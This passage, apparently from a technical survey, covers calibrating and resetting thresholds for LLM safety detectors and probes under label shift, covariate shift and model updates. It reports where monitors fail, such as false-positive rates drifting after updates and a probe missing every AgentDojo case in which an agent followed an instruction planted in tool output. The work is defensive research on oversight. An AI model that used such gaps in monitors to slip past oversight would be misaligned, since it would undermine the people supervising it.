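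No method in the study withstood every shift. Even with no shift, EM was off by about 1.5 percentage points, three times the harmful share in the running example. Larger samples and a rarer class would reduce that error, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the example, but these tests are far from the precision that rare harms require.

There is little evidence from moderation itself. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, write that nobody had yet discussed applying these methods to online content monitoring, but this overlooks Wu and Resnick's work. They estimated how the behaviour of 16,828 Reddit users changed after the platform banned many communities in 2020. But they too created their test samples by drawing users to match randomly chosen class shares, so the tests provide little evidence about other shifts. Some researchers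 are now working on covariate shift. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), for example, addresses it in data that form a network.

### Weaker assumptions

An operator can't estimate the harmful share from unlabelled data without assuming that something has stayed the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, explain why with a simple case. Even if the new inputs have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, the labels could be completely different. Several researchers have looked for assumptions that are weaker than prior shift but still strong enough to make an estimate possible.

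**Sparse joint shift.** Chen and colleagues allow the labels and a few input features to change together. The other features must keep the same distribution, given the label and the features that changed. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state the customers who leave look the same as before.

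This can correct an error in the FPR if its cause is visible. Suppose the running detector has an FPR of 1% in English and 3% in another language, and the validation data contain equal amounts of each, so the overall FPR is 2%. If the other language grows to three-quarters of the traffic, the overall FPR rises to 2.5% and the estimated harmful share to 1.07%, as in the first failure above. An operator who estimates the share separately for each language gets the correct 0.5% in both, but needs a large set of labelled benign prompts for each language.

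The operator doesn't have to know which features changed. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data are enough to determine the harmful share if the classes still look different in the unchanged features. The classes must also look different after setting aside any other small group of features that might have changed instead, so the method can't work if more than half of the features may shift. Their algorithm, SEES, searches for a reweighting of the old data that depends on only a few features and reproduces the new inputs. On real datasets with natural shifts, SEES cut the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66%.

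In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, Tasche (2023) shows that prior shift is the special case of sparse joint shift in which no features change, and that the condition for a unique answer generalises the confusion-matrix method. He also finds inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

The assumption suits moderation data when the features are attributes such as language, product or country. It suits the text itself much less, because a new writing style may slightly change most of the numbers a probe takes as input, leaving no short list of shifted features to find.

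**Conditional probability shift.** Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, have the operator choose the relevant features, z, beforehand. The probability of each label may change differently for each value of z, while the other features keep their distribution given z and the label. The correction is the same as for prior shift, except that the factor k now depends on the group:

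k(z) = new odds of harm in group z / old odds of harm in group z.

The new odds are unknown, so they are estimated with a version of the EM algorithm that fits a regression of the label on z.

This catches changes that leave the overall share the same. In their example, a disease becomes more common among older people, rising from 40% to 50%, and less common among younger people, falling from 20% to 10%. If the groups are of equal size, the overall share stays at 30%, so a method that corrects only for changes in the overall share makes no correction. Suppose instead that two products receive equal traffic, each 0.5% harmful, and attackers then move from one to the other until the shares are 0.9% and 0.1%. A calibrated score of 0.5 now means a 64% chance of harm in the first product and a 17% chance in the second.

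Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested the method on artificial data and on hospital records, where it classified patients better than methods that assume prior shift. The method seems to suit an operator who runs the same detector on several products, as long as harmful inputs within each product still look the same.

**Factorizable joint shift.** A prior shift followed by a covariate shift seems to describe live traffic reasonably well, since both the amount of harm and the mix of topics change. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) proves that any such sequence multiplies the old probability of each input-label pair by two factors, one that depends only on the input and one that depends only on the label.

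Unlabelled traffic doesn't determine how much of the change comes from prior shift and how much from covariate shift. For the running detector, a flag rate of 2.44% is compatible with a harmful share of 0.5% if the whole change is prior shift, and 3.1% if it is all covariate shift at the level of flags. With other combinations, any share between 0% and 100% would fit.

The EM algorithm still returns a single estimate of the harmful share. Tasche shows that its solution can be interpreted either as an approximate fit that assumes pure prior shift or as an exact fit that adds a covariate shift to explain the remaining difference. Once the algorithm has converged, the harmful share is the same under both interpretations, so a perfect fit to the new inputs is not evidence that the share is right.

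In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) study **relaxed label shift**, in which the class shares change freely and the inputs within each class change a little. They point out that even disease data, the standard example of prior shift, rarely satisfy the strict version, in which the inputs within each class stay the same. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself.

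In the running example, where the harm is rare, the error stays below 0.05 percentage points only if the FPR moves by no more than about 0.04 points. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are hard to verify with finite samples, and that the usual estimators are no longer guaranteed to approach the true shares as data accumulate.

Their experiments support the corrected classifier more than they support the theory. They covered 14 datasets and 560 pairs of source and target data, combining natural changes within the classes with artificial changes in the class shares. For text, the best approach overall was to train on the source data alone and then correct the predictions for the estimated shares, without adapting the model. The only text dataset they list is CivilComments, which is used for detecting toxic comments, so the result comes from a task close to moderation. But the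 result is about overall accuracy, and a detector can be very accurate overall while its estimate of a rare class's share is several times too high.

| Assumption | What may change | What must stay the same | Can unlabelled traffic determine the harmful share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse joint shift | The harmful share and a few features | The other features, given the label and the changed features | Yes, if the other features still separate the classes |
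| Conditional probability shift | The harmful share within each known group | Inputs of each class within each group | Yes, if the operator chose the right groups and the classes differ within them |
| Factorizable joint shift | The harmful share and the mix of inputs | The relative change in different inputs, which must be the same for both classes | No, not without a further constraint |
| Relaxed label shift | The harmful share, and each class slightly | Each class, approximately | Only approximately |

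None of these assumptions covers a disguise that only attackers adopt, such as writing harmful requests as stories. The disguise changes what harmful inputs look like within every language and product. It also violates factorizable joint shift, because harmful inputs become more like stories while benign inputs don't change, and it is usually too large a change for relaxed label shift. An operator could add "written as a story" to the list of features that may shift, but would then need labelled examples of harmful stories to measure how often the detector catches them.

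## Resetting the threshold on benign prompts

An operator with a false-positive budget doesn't have to estimate the harmful share at all. The FPR depends only on how benign inputs score, so the operator can choose the threshold from benign prompts alone:

1. Collect benign prompts that resemble current traffic and that nobody used to train the detector.
2. Score them with the detector, and with the language model it reads, as both run now.
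3. Sort the scores and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more of the prompts than the budget allows. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, this is the tenth-highest score.

Benign prompts are easy to collect when harm is rare. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, reviewers need to label about 1,005 random prompts to find 1,000 benign ones, but about 200,000 to find 1,000 harmful ones. Benign traffic also tends to change more slowly than attacks, which is one reason Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recommends tying a security detector's scores to the FPR.

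After a change to the language model that a probe reads, the operator can rescore old benign prompts and choose a new threshold from those scores. If only the traffic has changed, the old prompts' scores stay the same, so the operator needs new prompts. The new threshold meets the budget only for prompts like those used to set it, and a threshold set on curated prompts can far exceed the budget on real users' prompts.

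### How many benign prompts are enough

With 1,000 prompts and a target FPR of 1%, the threshold depends on the scores of about ten prompts. Shire and Kim calculate that the resulting FPR on new benign prompts has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, so it will usually lie between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. On a service with a million benign prompts a day, that is 4,000 to 16,000 false alarms daily.

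Berlin gives a rule for planning the sample size. The operator needs about 4/(r²p) benign prompts, where p is the target FPR and r is the acceptable relative error, such as 0.25 for 25% either way.

| Target FPR | Within 50% of target | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the budget requires ten times as many prompts, because what counts is the number of benign prompts near the threshold.

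Some operators use several thresholds, for example blocking at an FPR of 0.1% and sending an alert at 1%. Berlin's method converts every raw score to a new scale on which 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The developer refits the conversion on benign scores at each release, so users of the detector can keep their settings. In Berlin's test on credit card transactions, a conversion fitted on about 60,000 legitimate transactions gave FPRs within 2.3% of their targets, in relative terms, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. At 0.01% the error was 7.2%, but only 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions crossed that threshold, so the true rate could have been from half to 1.6 times the target. The test used one detector and a random split of one dataset, so it shows only that the conversion is accurate when benign inputs don't change.

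### A threshold with a stated confidence

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of the sample exceeds the budget about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this by drawing 1,000 artificial datasets and setting a threshold on each for an FPR of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

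Their remedy is to choose a somewhat higher score from the same sorted list. Let α be the budget, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of all benign inputs exceed. The operator doesn't know q, but the FPR is over budget only if the threshold is below q. Suppose the operator takes the k-th lowest of n benign scores as the threshold and flags only inputs that score strictly above it. This threshold is below q only if at least k of the n scores are below q, and each score is below q with probability 1 − α. The chance of exceeding the budget is therefore at most a binomial sum:

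P(FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)<sup>j</sup> α<sup>n−j</sup>, for j from k to n.

The operator picks the smallest k that brings this sum below an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the detector is.

If the sample is too small, even its highest score is too low a threshold. For the highest score the sum is (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>, so the operator needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) benign prompts. At 95% confidence, that is 299 prompts for a 1% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget.

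The guarantee reduces detection somewhat, but the reduction shrinks as the sample grows. The table uses the normal example from earlier sections, in which an FPR of exactly 1% gives a TPR of 75%.

| Benign prompts | Threshold for a 1% budget at 95% confidence | Average FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% | 73% |

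*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares high-probability control with conformal risk control, a weaker guarantee that keeps the FPR within budget only on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, conformal risk control allows nine flags in the sample instead of four, but any one operator then has about a 46% chance of exceeding the budget. High-probability control makes more sense for an operator who will set the threshold once and keep it for months.

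Both guarantees assume that the benign prompts in the sample and those in live traffic come from the same distribution. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the FPR can exceed the promised bound when they don't. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an AI agent. The order-statistic rule, applied to 100 cases, gave a threshold whose FPR should have been below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On 75 test cases built from other user tasks, the main probe had an FPR of 18.7%, and a version combined with text features had an FPR of 20.0%. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of an FPR of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

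The sample must also consist of independent examples of the unit over which the operator counts false alarms, such as a whole task. If an agent's task gives a probe ten chances to raise an alarm, and each has a 1% chance of a false one, up to 10% of harmless tasks will set it off. The operator should therefore record the highest score in each task and apply the rule to those scores. This can shrink a large dataset considerably. Another of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent benign task templates. Even a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold.

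### What model updates do to a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim measured how far a fixed threshold drifts when only the language model changes. They trained linear probes on hidden states, using prompts from two public safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on both datasets, for a total of 18 test cells. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into those that set the threshold and those that tested it.

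The table shows six of the cells. An FPR ratio of 2 means that the rate doubled.

| Update | FPR ratio | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct (Aegis 2.0) | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
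| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.1 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 splits.) The update in the last row is the only one that made the detector much more permissive, and it halved detection. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, so an operator who checked only the ranking would have found nothing wrong.

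The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine cells in the first phase of the study. In the second phase, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. Every update in the first phase started from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, while nearly all in the second started from models already trained to follow instructions. The phases also differed in how the prompts were formatted, and Shire and Kim say their design can't separate the effect of formatting from that of the starting model. The results therefore don't establish that updates between finished chat models are safer.

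They found clearer evidence that the content of the training matters. Starting from one Mistral model, they fine-tuned copies on either a general instruction dataset or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, for the same number of steps. On a log scale, the safety-trained copies' FPRs were 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from the target as those of the copies trained on general instructions. The safety training seems to have moved benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, although each result comes from a single training run. If this holds more widely, safety training may be especially likely to move a detector's FPR away from its target.

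Setting the thresholds for a looser FPR budget of 5% helped somewhat, as the rate doubled in five of the 18 cells instead of ten. The FPR of a small neural network reading the same hidden states also doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cells, so the drift isn't limited to linear probes. All the language models had publicly available weights and at most nine billion parameters, so the size of the drift in much larger models is unknown.

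### Estimating the drift from the mean and spread

Most of these changes have a simple description. Shire and Kim's two-moment model assumes that an update shifts all benign scores by a constant and stretches or squeezes them around their mean:

new score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × new standard deviation / old standard deviation.

Suppose benign scores follow N(0,1), the threshold is 2.33, and an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The threshold is now 1.53 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, so the FPR rises from 1% to about 6.4%. The change in mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%.

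Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for 63 combinations of update and model layer before they had the scores. The two-moment model's change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of them, compared with 46 for a model that allowed only a shift. Many of these combinations were easy to get right because their FPR had barely changed. In the 22 where the FPR had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model met that standard in 17 and the shift-only model in nine. The two-moment model uses the mean and standard deviation of scores from after the update, so it can describe the drift but not predict it.

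The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update. Assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed, the operator then estimates the FPR at the current threshold for each set. The check raises an alarm if the estimated FPR has at least doubled or halved.

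Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the FPR on other benign prompts had actually doubled or halved.

| Check | Share of damaged combinations flagged | Share of undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| FPR estimated from mean and spread | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Stored prompts above the threshold, counted directly | 0.936 | 0.886 |
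| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or to below 0.70 | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions, so it also reacts to changes that don't affect the FPR. Counting the prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, but the estimate is more useful when the operator has few prompts, because it uses every score, while the count depends on the few near the threshold. With 200 stored prompts, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than the count did.

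The normal approximation is less reliable when the scores have a long upper tail. When Shire and Kim added artificial offsets to all the scores, the check still flagged 0.951 of the damaged cases but cleared only 0.568 of the undamaged ones. An operator who runs the check has already rescored the stored prompts, so resetting the threshold takes almost no extra work. An alarm is probably most useful as a reason to find out what else the update changed.

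### What a reset restored

Shire and Kim reset the threshold in the nine first-phase cells, using 1,000 benign prompts scored through the updated model. The average FPR was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target with the stored prompts that had set the original threshold, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh benign prompts from the same source. The reset required one pass of 1,000 prompts through the updated model. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used for this.

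These figures are averages over many random splits, but any single reset is still subject to the sampling error described above. The prompts used for the reset also came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so the results show that a reset corrects for the new model but don't show whether it would also correct for new kinds of traffic.

Shire and Kim tried a more elaborate repair, which did worse. They fitted a map from the new model's hidden states back to the old model's, so that the probe would receive inputs like those it was trained on. AUROC stayed high, but one way of fitting the map left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case. Another way did better but still missed by that much in 13 of 27 cases. An operator who realigns hidden states should therefore measure the FPR afterwards and will often have to reset the threshold too.

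A contaminated reference set can disable the detector, so its provenance must be protected.

### Matching the old flag rate on live traffic

An operator who has kept no benign prompts can move the threshold until the detector flags the same share of traffic as it did before the update, such as 1.7%. This needs no labels or stored prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, it worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, with an FPR of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

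It failed when the harmful share changed at the same time. When the share rose from 1% before the update to 5% after it, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target. The TPR fell to between 0.205 and 0.229 in the seven Aegis 2.0 cells, and to 0.312 and 0.320 in the two WildGuardMix cells. When the share rose to 25%, the TPR was below 0.07 in every cell.

The normal example shows why, even without a model update. At a threshold of 2.33 and a harmful share of 1%, the detector flags 1.74% of traffic. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the flag rate rises to 4.7% because there is more harm to catch. The operator would have to raise the threshold to about 3.41 to bring the flag rate back to 1.74%.

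| Per 100,000 inputs | 1% harmful, threshold 2.33 | 5% harmful, threshold 2.33 | 5% harmful, threshold 3.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful inputs flagged | 750 | 3,750 | 1,710 |
| Benign inputs flagged | 990 | 950 | 30 |
| TPR | 75% | 75% | 34% |

The detector was working normally, but the correction made it miss two-thirds of the harmful inputs during a surge of attacks. The rule produces 1,740 flags for 5,000 harmful inputs, so even a perfect detector would have a TPR of only 35%.

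A fall in the harmful share causes the opposite problem. In the running example, the detector flagged 10.8% of inputs when a tenth of them were harmful. If the operator keeps that flag rate after the harmful share drops to 0.5%, at least 10,300 of the 10,800 flags per 100,000 inputs must be false alarms, and the FPR rises from 2% to more than 10%.

Flag-rate matching assumes that any change in the flag rate comes from the scores, whereas the estimators in the previous two sections assume it comes from the harmful share. Shire and Kim point out that the flag rate alone can't distinguish the two causes. An operator can avoid the problem by saving a sample of traffic before the update and running it through both models, because the harmful share of a fixed set of prompts can't change.

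Recomputing a probe's feature statistics on live traffic fails for a similar reason. A probe usually standardises each hidden feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and an operator can recompute both after an update. When Shire and Kim recomputed them on the probe's training prompts, half of which were harmful, the FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. On simulated live traffic that was 1% harmful, it was 4.7 to 24.4 times the target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cells. The original statistics placed zero between the two classes, while those from live traffic place it at the average benign prompt, which raises benign scores towards the threshold.

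### Detection after a reset

Resetting the threshold controls the FPR but not the TPR. After the worst Mistral update, the TPR on Aegis 2.0 doubled from 0.396 to 0.791, but only because the detector flagged 15% of benign prompts. The reset lowered the TPR to 0.351, slightly below its original value. On WildGuardMix, the same update raised the TPR from 0.713 to 0.894, and the reset lowered it to 0.626. In the other first-phase cells, the TPR after the reset was close to its original value or higher.

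The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, which halved detection, belongs to the second phase, for which Shire and Kim report no resets. Since AUROC fell by only 0.004, lowering the threshold would probably recover much of the lost detection. But AUROC can be high even when a detector catches little at the FPR the operator can accept. One of Gao's AgentDojo probes had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold set for an FPR of 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

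How much a detector catches within a false-alarm budget depends on the quality of its scores. Schirmer and colleagues applied the same thresholding methods to two detectors and kept both within budget. A small model trained to spot harmful text word by word caught nearly all the harmful responses in its test set. They ran the other detector, a general-purpose safety classifier called Llama Guard, on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. Its detection rate never reached 80%, even with generous budgets.

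An operator who has kept labelled harmful prompts can measure the new TPR by scoring them through the updated model, again without new labels. Measuring it separately for each category of harm is worthwhile. Shire and Kim deliberately built some updates that weakened detection of a single category, and in several of them neither AUROC nor the benign scores revealed the loss. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, designed after those results were known, detected all of these cases.

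## When the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not

A threshold set on stored benign prompts may no longer meet its false-positive budget under covariate shift, for example when users bring new topics, languages or products. The harm depends on how well the detector's scores describe individual inputs.

If a detector gave every input its true probability of harm, an operator minimising expected loss would not need a new cutoff when the mix of inputs changed, because the best cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the cutoff is 0.1. Ordinary questions are harmful 0.1% of the time, questions about computer security 20% of the time, and explicit requests for an attack 90% of the time, so the detector flags everything except the ordinary questions. If several security firms then sign up and security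 questions grow from 2% of traffic to 10%, the best cutoff is still 0.1.

| Per 100,000 inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Explicit requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All harmful inputs | 1,397 | 2,989 |
| FPR | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| TPR | 93% | 97% |
| Precision | 43% | 26% |

The FPR has risen almost fivefold, but a threshold of 0.1 still minimizes the loss from errors. For an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 2%, the only threshold that qualifies lets every security question through, which cuts the TPR to 30%.

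### Why the calibration curve moves

A real detector gives many different inputs the same score. Wu and Resnick write the harmful share at a given score as an average over the inputs z that receive it:

p(harmful | score) = Σ p(harmful | z) × p(z | score).

Covariate shift leaves p(harmful | z) alone but can change p(z | score), the mix of inputs behind the score.

Suppose the detector gives two kinds of text a score of 0.6. Requests to get into an online account are harmful 80% of the time, and pleas from people who say they are locked out of their own account are harmful 20% of the time. The validation data contain twice as many requests as pleas, so 60% of the inputs at this score are harmful and the detector is calibrated there. The company then adds the chatbot to its customer support page, and pleas outnumber requests three to one, so 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35% of the inputs at this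 score are harmful.

An operator with a cutoff of 0.5 should stop flagging these inputs, but they still score 0.6, so the classifier still flags them. Moving the threshold may not help. If half of the inputs that score 0.5 are still harmful, they are now more likely to be harmful than inputs that score 0.6, and any threshold that flags inputs at 0.5 also flags those at 0.6.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured how changes to the inputs affect the calibration of a harmfulness score computed from the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B. They altered harmful and benign prompts in the same way, so that the alteration gave no clue to the label. Paraphrasing raised the calibration error from 4.5% to 20.3% and lowered AUROC from 0.985 to 0.858. Fitting a new score-to-probability map on the source data reduced the source error to 0.9% and improved calibration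 on five shifted datasets. But on English prompts that had been translated into another language and back, the same map raised the error from 4.1% to 17.1%, although the detector ranked those prompts as accurately as the originals. A map fitted to the source data can therefore worsen calibration on new data where it was already good.

### Evidence across languages

Translation is a useful test of covariate shift because it changes the text but ideally preserves its meaning and correct label. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each possible answer to a query, such as whether a request is harmful. Accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but the models' confidence was only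 1.8 points lower.

A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. Resetting the threshold in each language raised average accuracy on new items to 93.7% with 50 labelled items and 94.9% with 500, but the models answered fewer queries as a result. At 95% accuracy, they could answer 85% of queries in English but only 60% in Tamil, partly because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil.

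Most of these tasks were unrelated to safety, but some of the largest losses were on a toxicity benchmark with human translations, where accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, describe a case where a new threshold works better. In three chat models, they used a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful from harmless prompts in ten widely used languages, and tested it on languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Khmer. Harmful prompts scored lower in these languages, but AUROC stayed above 0.85 in most of them. One or two labelled examples of each class were often enough to find a better threshold. However, about half the test set was harmful, and they chose thresholds for overall F1. Confirming with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps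 the false-positive rate within 1% still takes at least 299 benign prompts in each language.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request and left the AI agent's actions and their labels unchanged. They tested 19 guards, which decide whether to block each action. On Amharic requests, Nemotron 3.5 30B's false positive rate rose by 5.0 points, while the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B's true positive rate fell by 7.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in any language they were tested on.

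The study didn't test separate thresholds for each language, and for some guards they would probably help little. A few long instructions caused most of the changed verdicts. One Turkish instruction raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. A threshold high enough to correct that would also apply to all the Turkish requests that TS-Guard handles normally.

Machine translation can make these problems look smaller than they are. Du and colleagues tested models on human and machine translations of the same items, and accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons (87.1% versus 81.2% on one benchmark). An operator who machine-translates English validation prompts may therefore overestimate how well the detector will work. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's translations also came from a language model, so the guards might do worse on requests written by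 native speakers.

A new language can also bring a new labelling rule, in which case the shift isn't purely covariate. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark from the AI regulations of 13 jurisdictions because safety requirements differ between them. If local law forbids something that the original policy allowed, translated examples of it will have the wrong label.

### Evidence across subjects and sources

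Changes of subject or source can move thresholds just as far. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set jailbreak detectors' thresholds for an FPR of 5% on Dolly, a set of curated prompts, and applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. One detector's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it read. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, another set of real users' prompts. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than those set on Dolly, so a larger sample of curated prompts wouldn't have solved the problem.

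*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports a similar failure for classifiers of images and text, even after calibration. Two methods with a target false positive rate of 5% averaged 5.1% and 6.0% on new examples from the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another.

Detectors can also miss harm in specialist subjects. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on prompts full of financial, medical and legal terms. One harmful prompt is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. ShieldGemma's F1 was 38.5% on medical prompts and 2.4% on financial ones, compared with an average of 68.4% on public safety benchmarks. WildGuard's F1 was 84.4% across the three specialist subjects, almost the same as its average on the public benchmarks.

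F1 at a fixed threshold can't show whether ShieldGemma ranked the financial prompts badly or just scored them all too low. ShieldGemma's policy may also differ from the benchmark's, which counts unqualified professional advice as harmful. An operator would need to measure AUROC within each subject, using labels that follow the operator's own policy, before deciding that the detector needs retraining.

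### Reweighting old labelled data

Old labelled data can still describe new traffic if the operator counts each example according to how much more or less common its kind has become. The weight is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of meeting input x in the source and in the target. An example of a kind that is now three times as common counts three times. Because p(y|x) hasn't changed, a weighted average over the source equals an ordinary average over the target:

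Σ p(x) p(y|x) × w(x) f(x, y) = Σ q(x) p(y|x) f(x, y).

Here f can be any quantity the operator wants to average, such as the loss from an error. This is importance weighting, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

In the account example, suppose access requests have fallen from 2% of all traffic to 1%, and pleas from locked-out users have risen from 1% to 3%, so their weights are 0.5 and 3. Of 300 old examples that scored 0.6, 200 were access requests (160 harmful) and 100 were pleas (20 harmful). The weighted harmful count is 160 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 140, and the weighted total is 200 × 0.5 + 100 × 3 = 400. Dividing the two gives the correct new harmful rate at that score, 35%, without any new labels. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses the same weights to refit the whole map from score to probability.

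An operator can also reset a threshold by reweighting labelled examples to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose the operator has 10,000 labelled benign prompts, 9,000 in English and 1,000 in Swahili, and the detector flags 1% of the English ones and 6% of the Swahili ones. The overall false positive rate (FPR) is 1.5%. If Swahili grows to half of benign traffic, each English prompt gets a weight of 0.56 and each Swahili prompt a weight of 5, and the weighted FPR is 3.5%. To return to 1.5%, the operator sorts the prompts by score and picks the lowest threshold at which the flagged prompts carry no more than 1.5% of the total weight.

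When only the language mix has changed, a separate threshold for each language is usually better than weighting. Weighting is more useful for changes that no single label captures, such as a gradual move towards longer and more technical prompts.

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for free text, so the operator has to estimate their ratio. The usual method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no harm labels. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) estimates the ratio by multiplying this classifier's odds that an input is new by the number of old inputs divided by the number of new ones. With 10,000 old inputs and 5,000 new ones, an input that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being new has odds of 4 and gets a weight of 4 × 2 = 8.

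### Uneven weights shrink the sample

When a few examples carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted examples would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The table shows what happens when Swahili makes up half of new traffic and the operator has 10,000 labelled prompts.

| Swahili prompts among the 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
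|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 50 | 396 |
| 10 | 500 | 40 |

With ten Swahili prompts, a single false alarm among them adds five percentage points to the estimated FPR. Collecting more English prompts wouldn't help.

Operators can clip the largest weights or raise every weight to a power below one, which makes the weights more even. Either change reduces the noise but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* points out that the best compromise depends on things the operator doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated ratios are.

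### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single yes-or-no answer with a set of plausible labels. For each of a set of labelled examples, the operator records one minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label, then chooses a cutoff that about 90% of these values don't exceed. A label is plausible for a new input if one minus its probability doesn't exceed the cutoff. If only one label, "harmful" or "benign", qualifies, the system acts on it. Otherwise it abstains, for example by sending the input to a reviewer. The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided that the labelled examples and new inputs come from the same distribution. The share of inputs whose set contains the correct label is called coverage.

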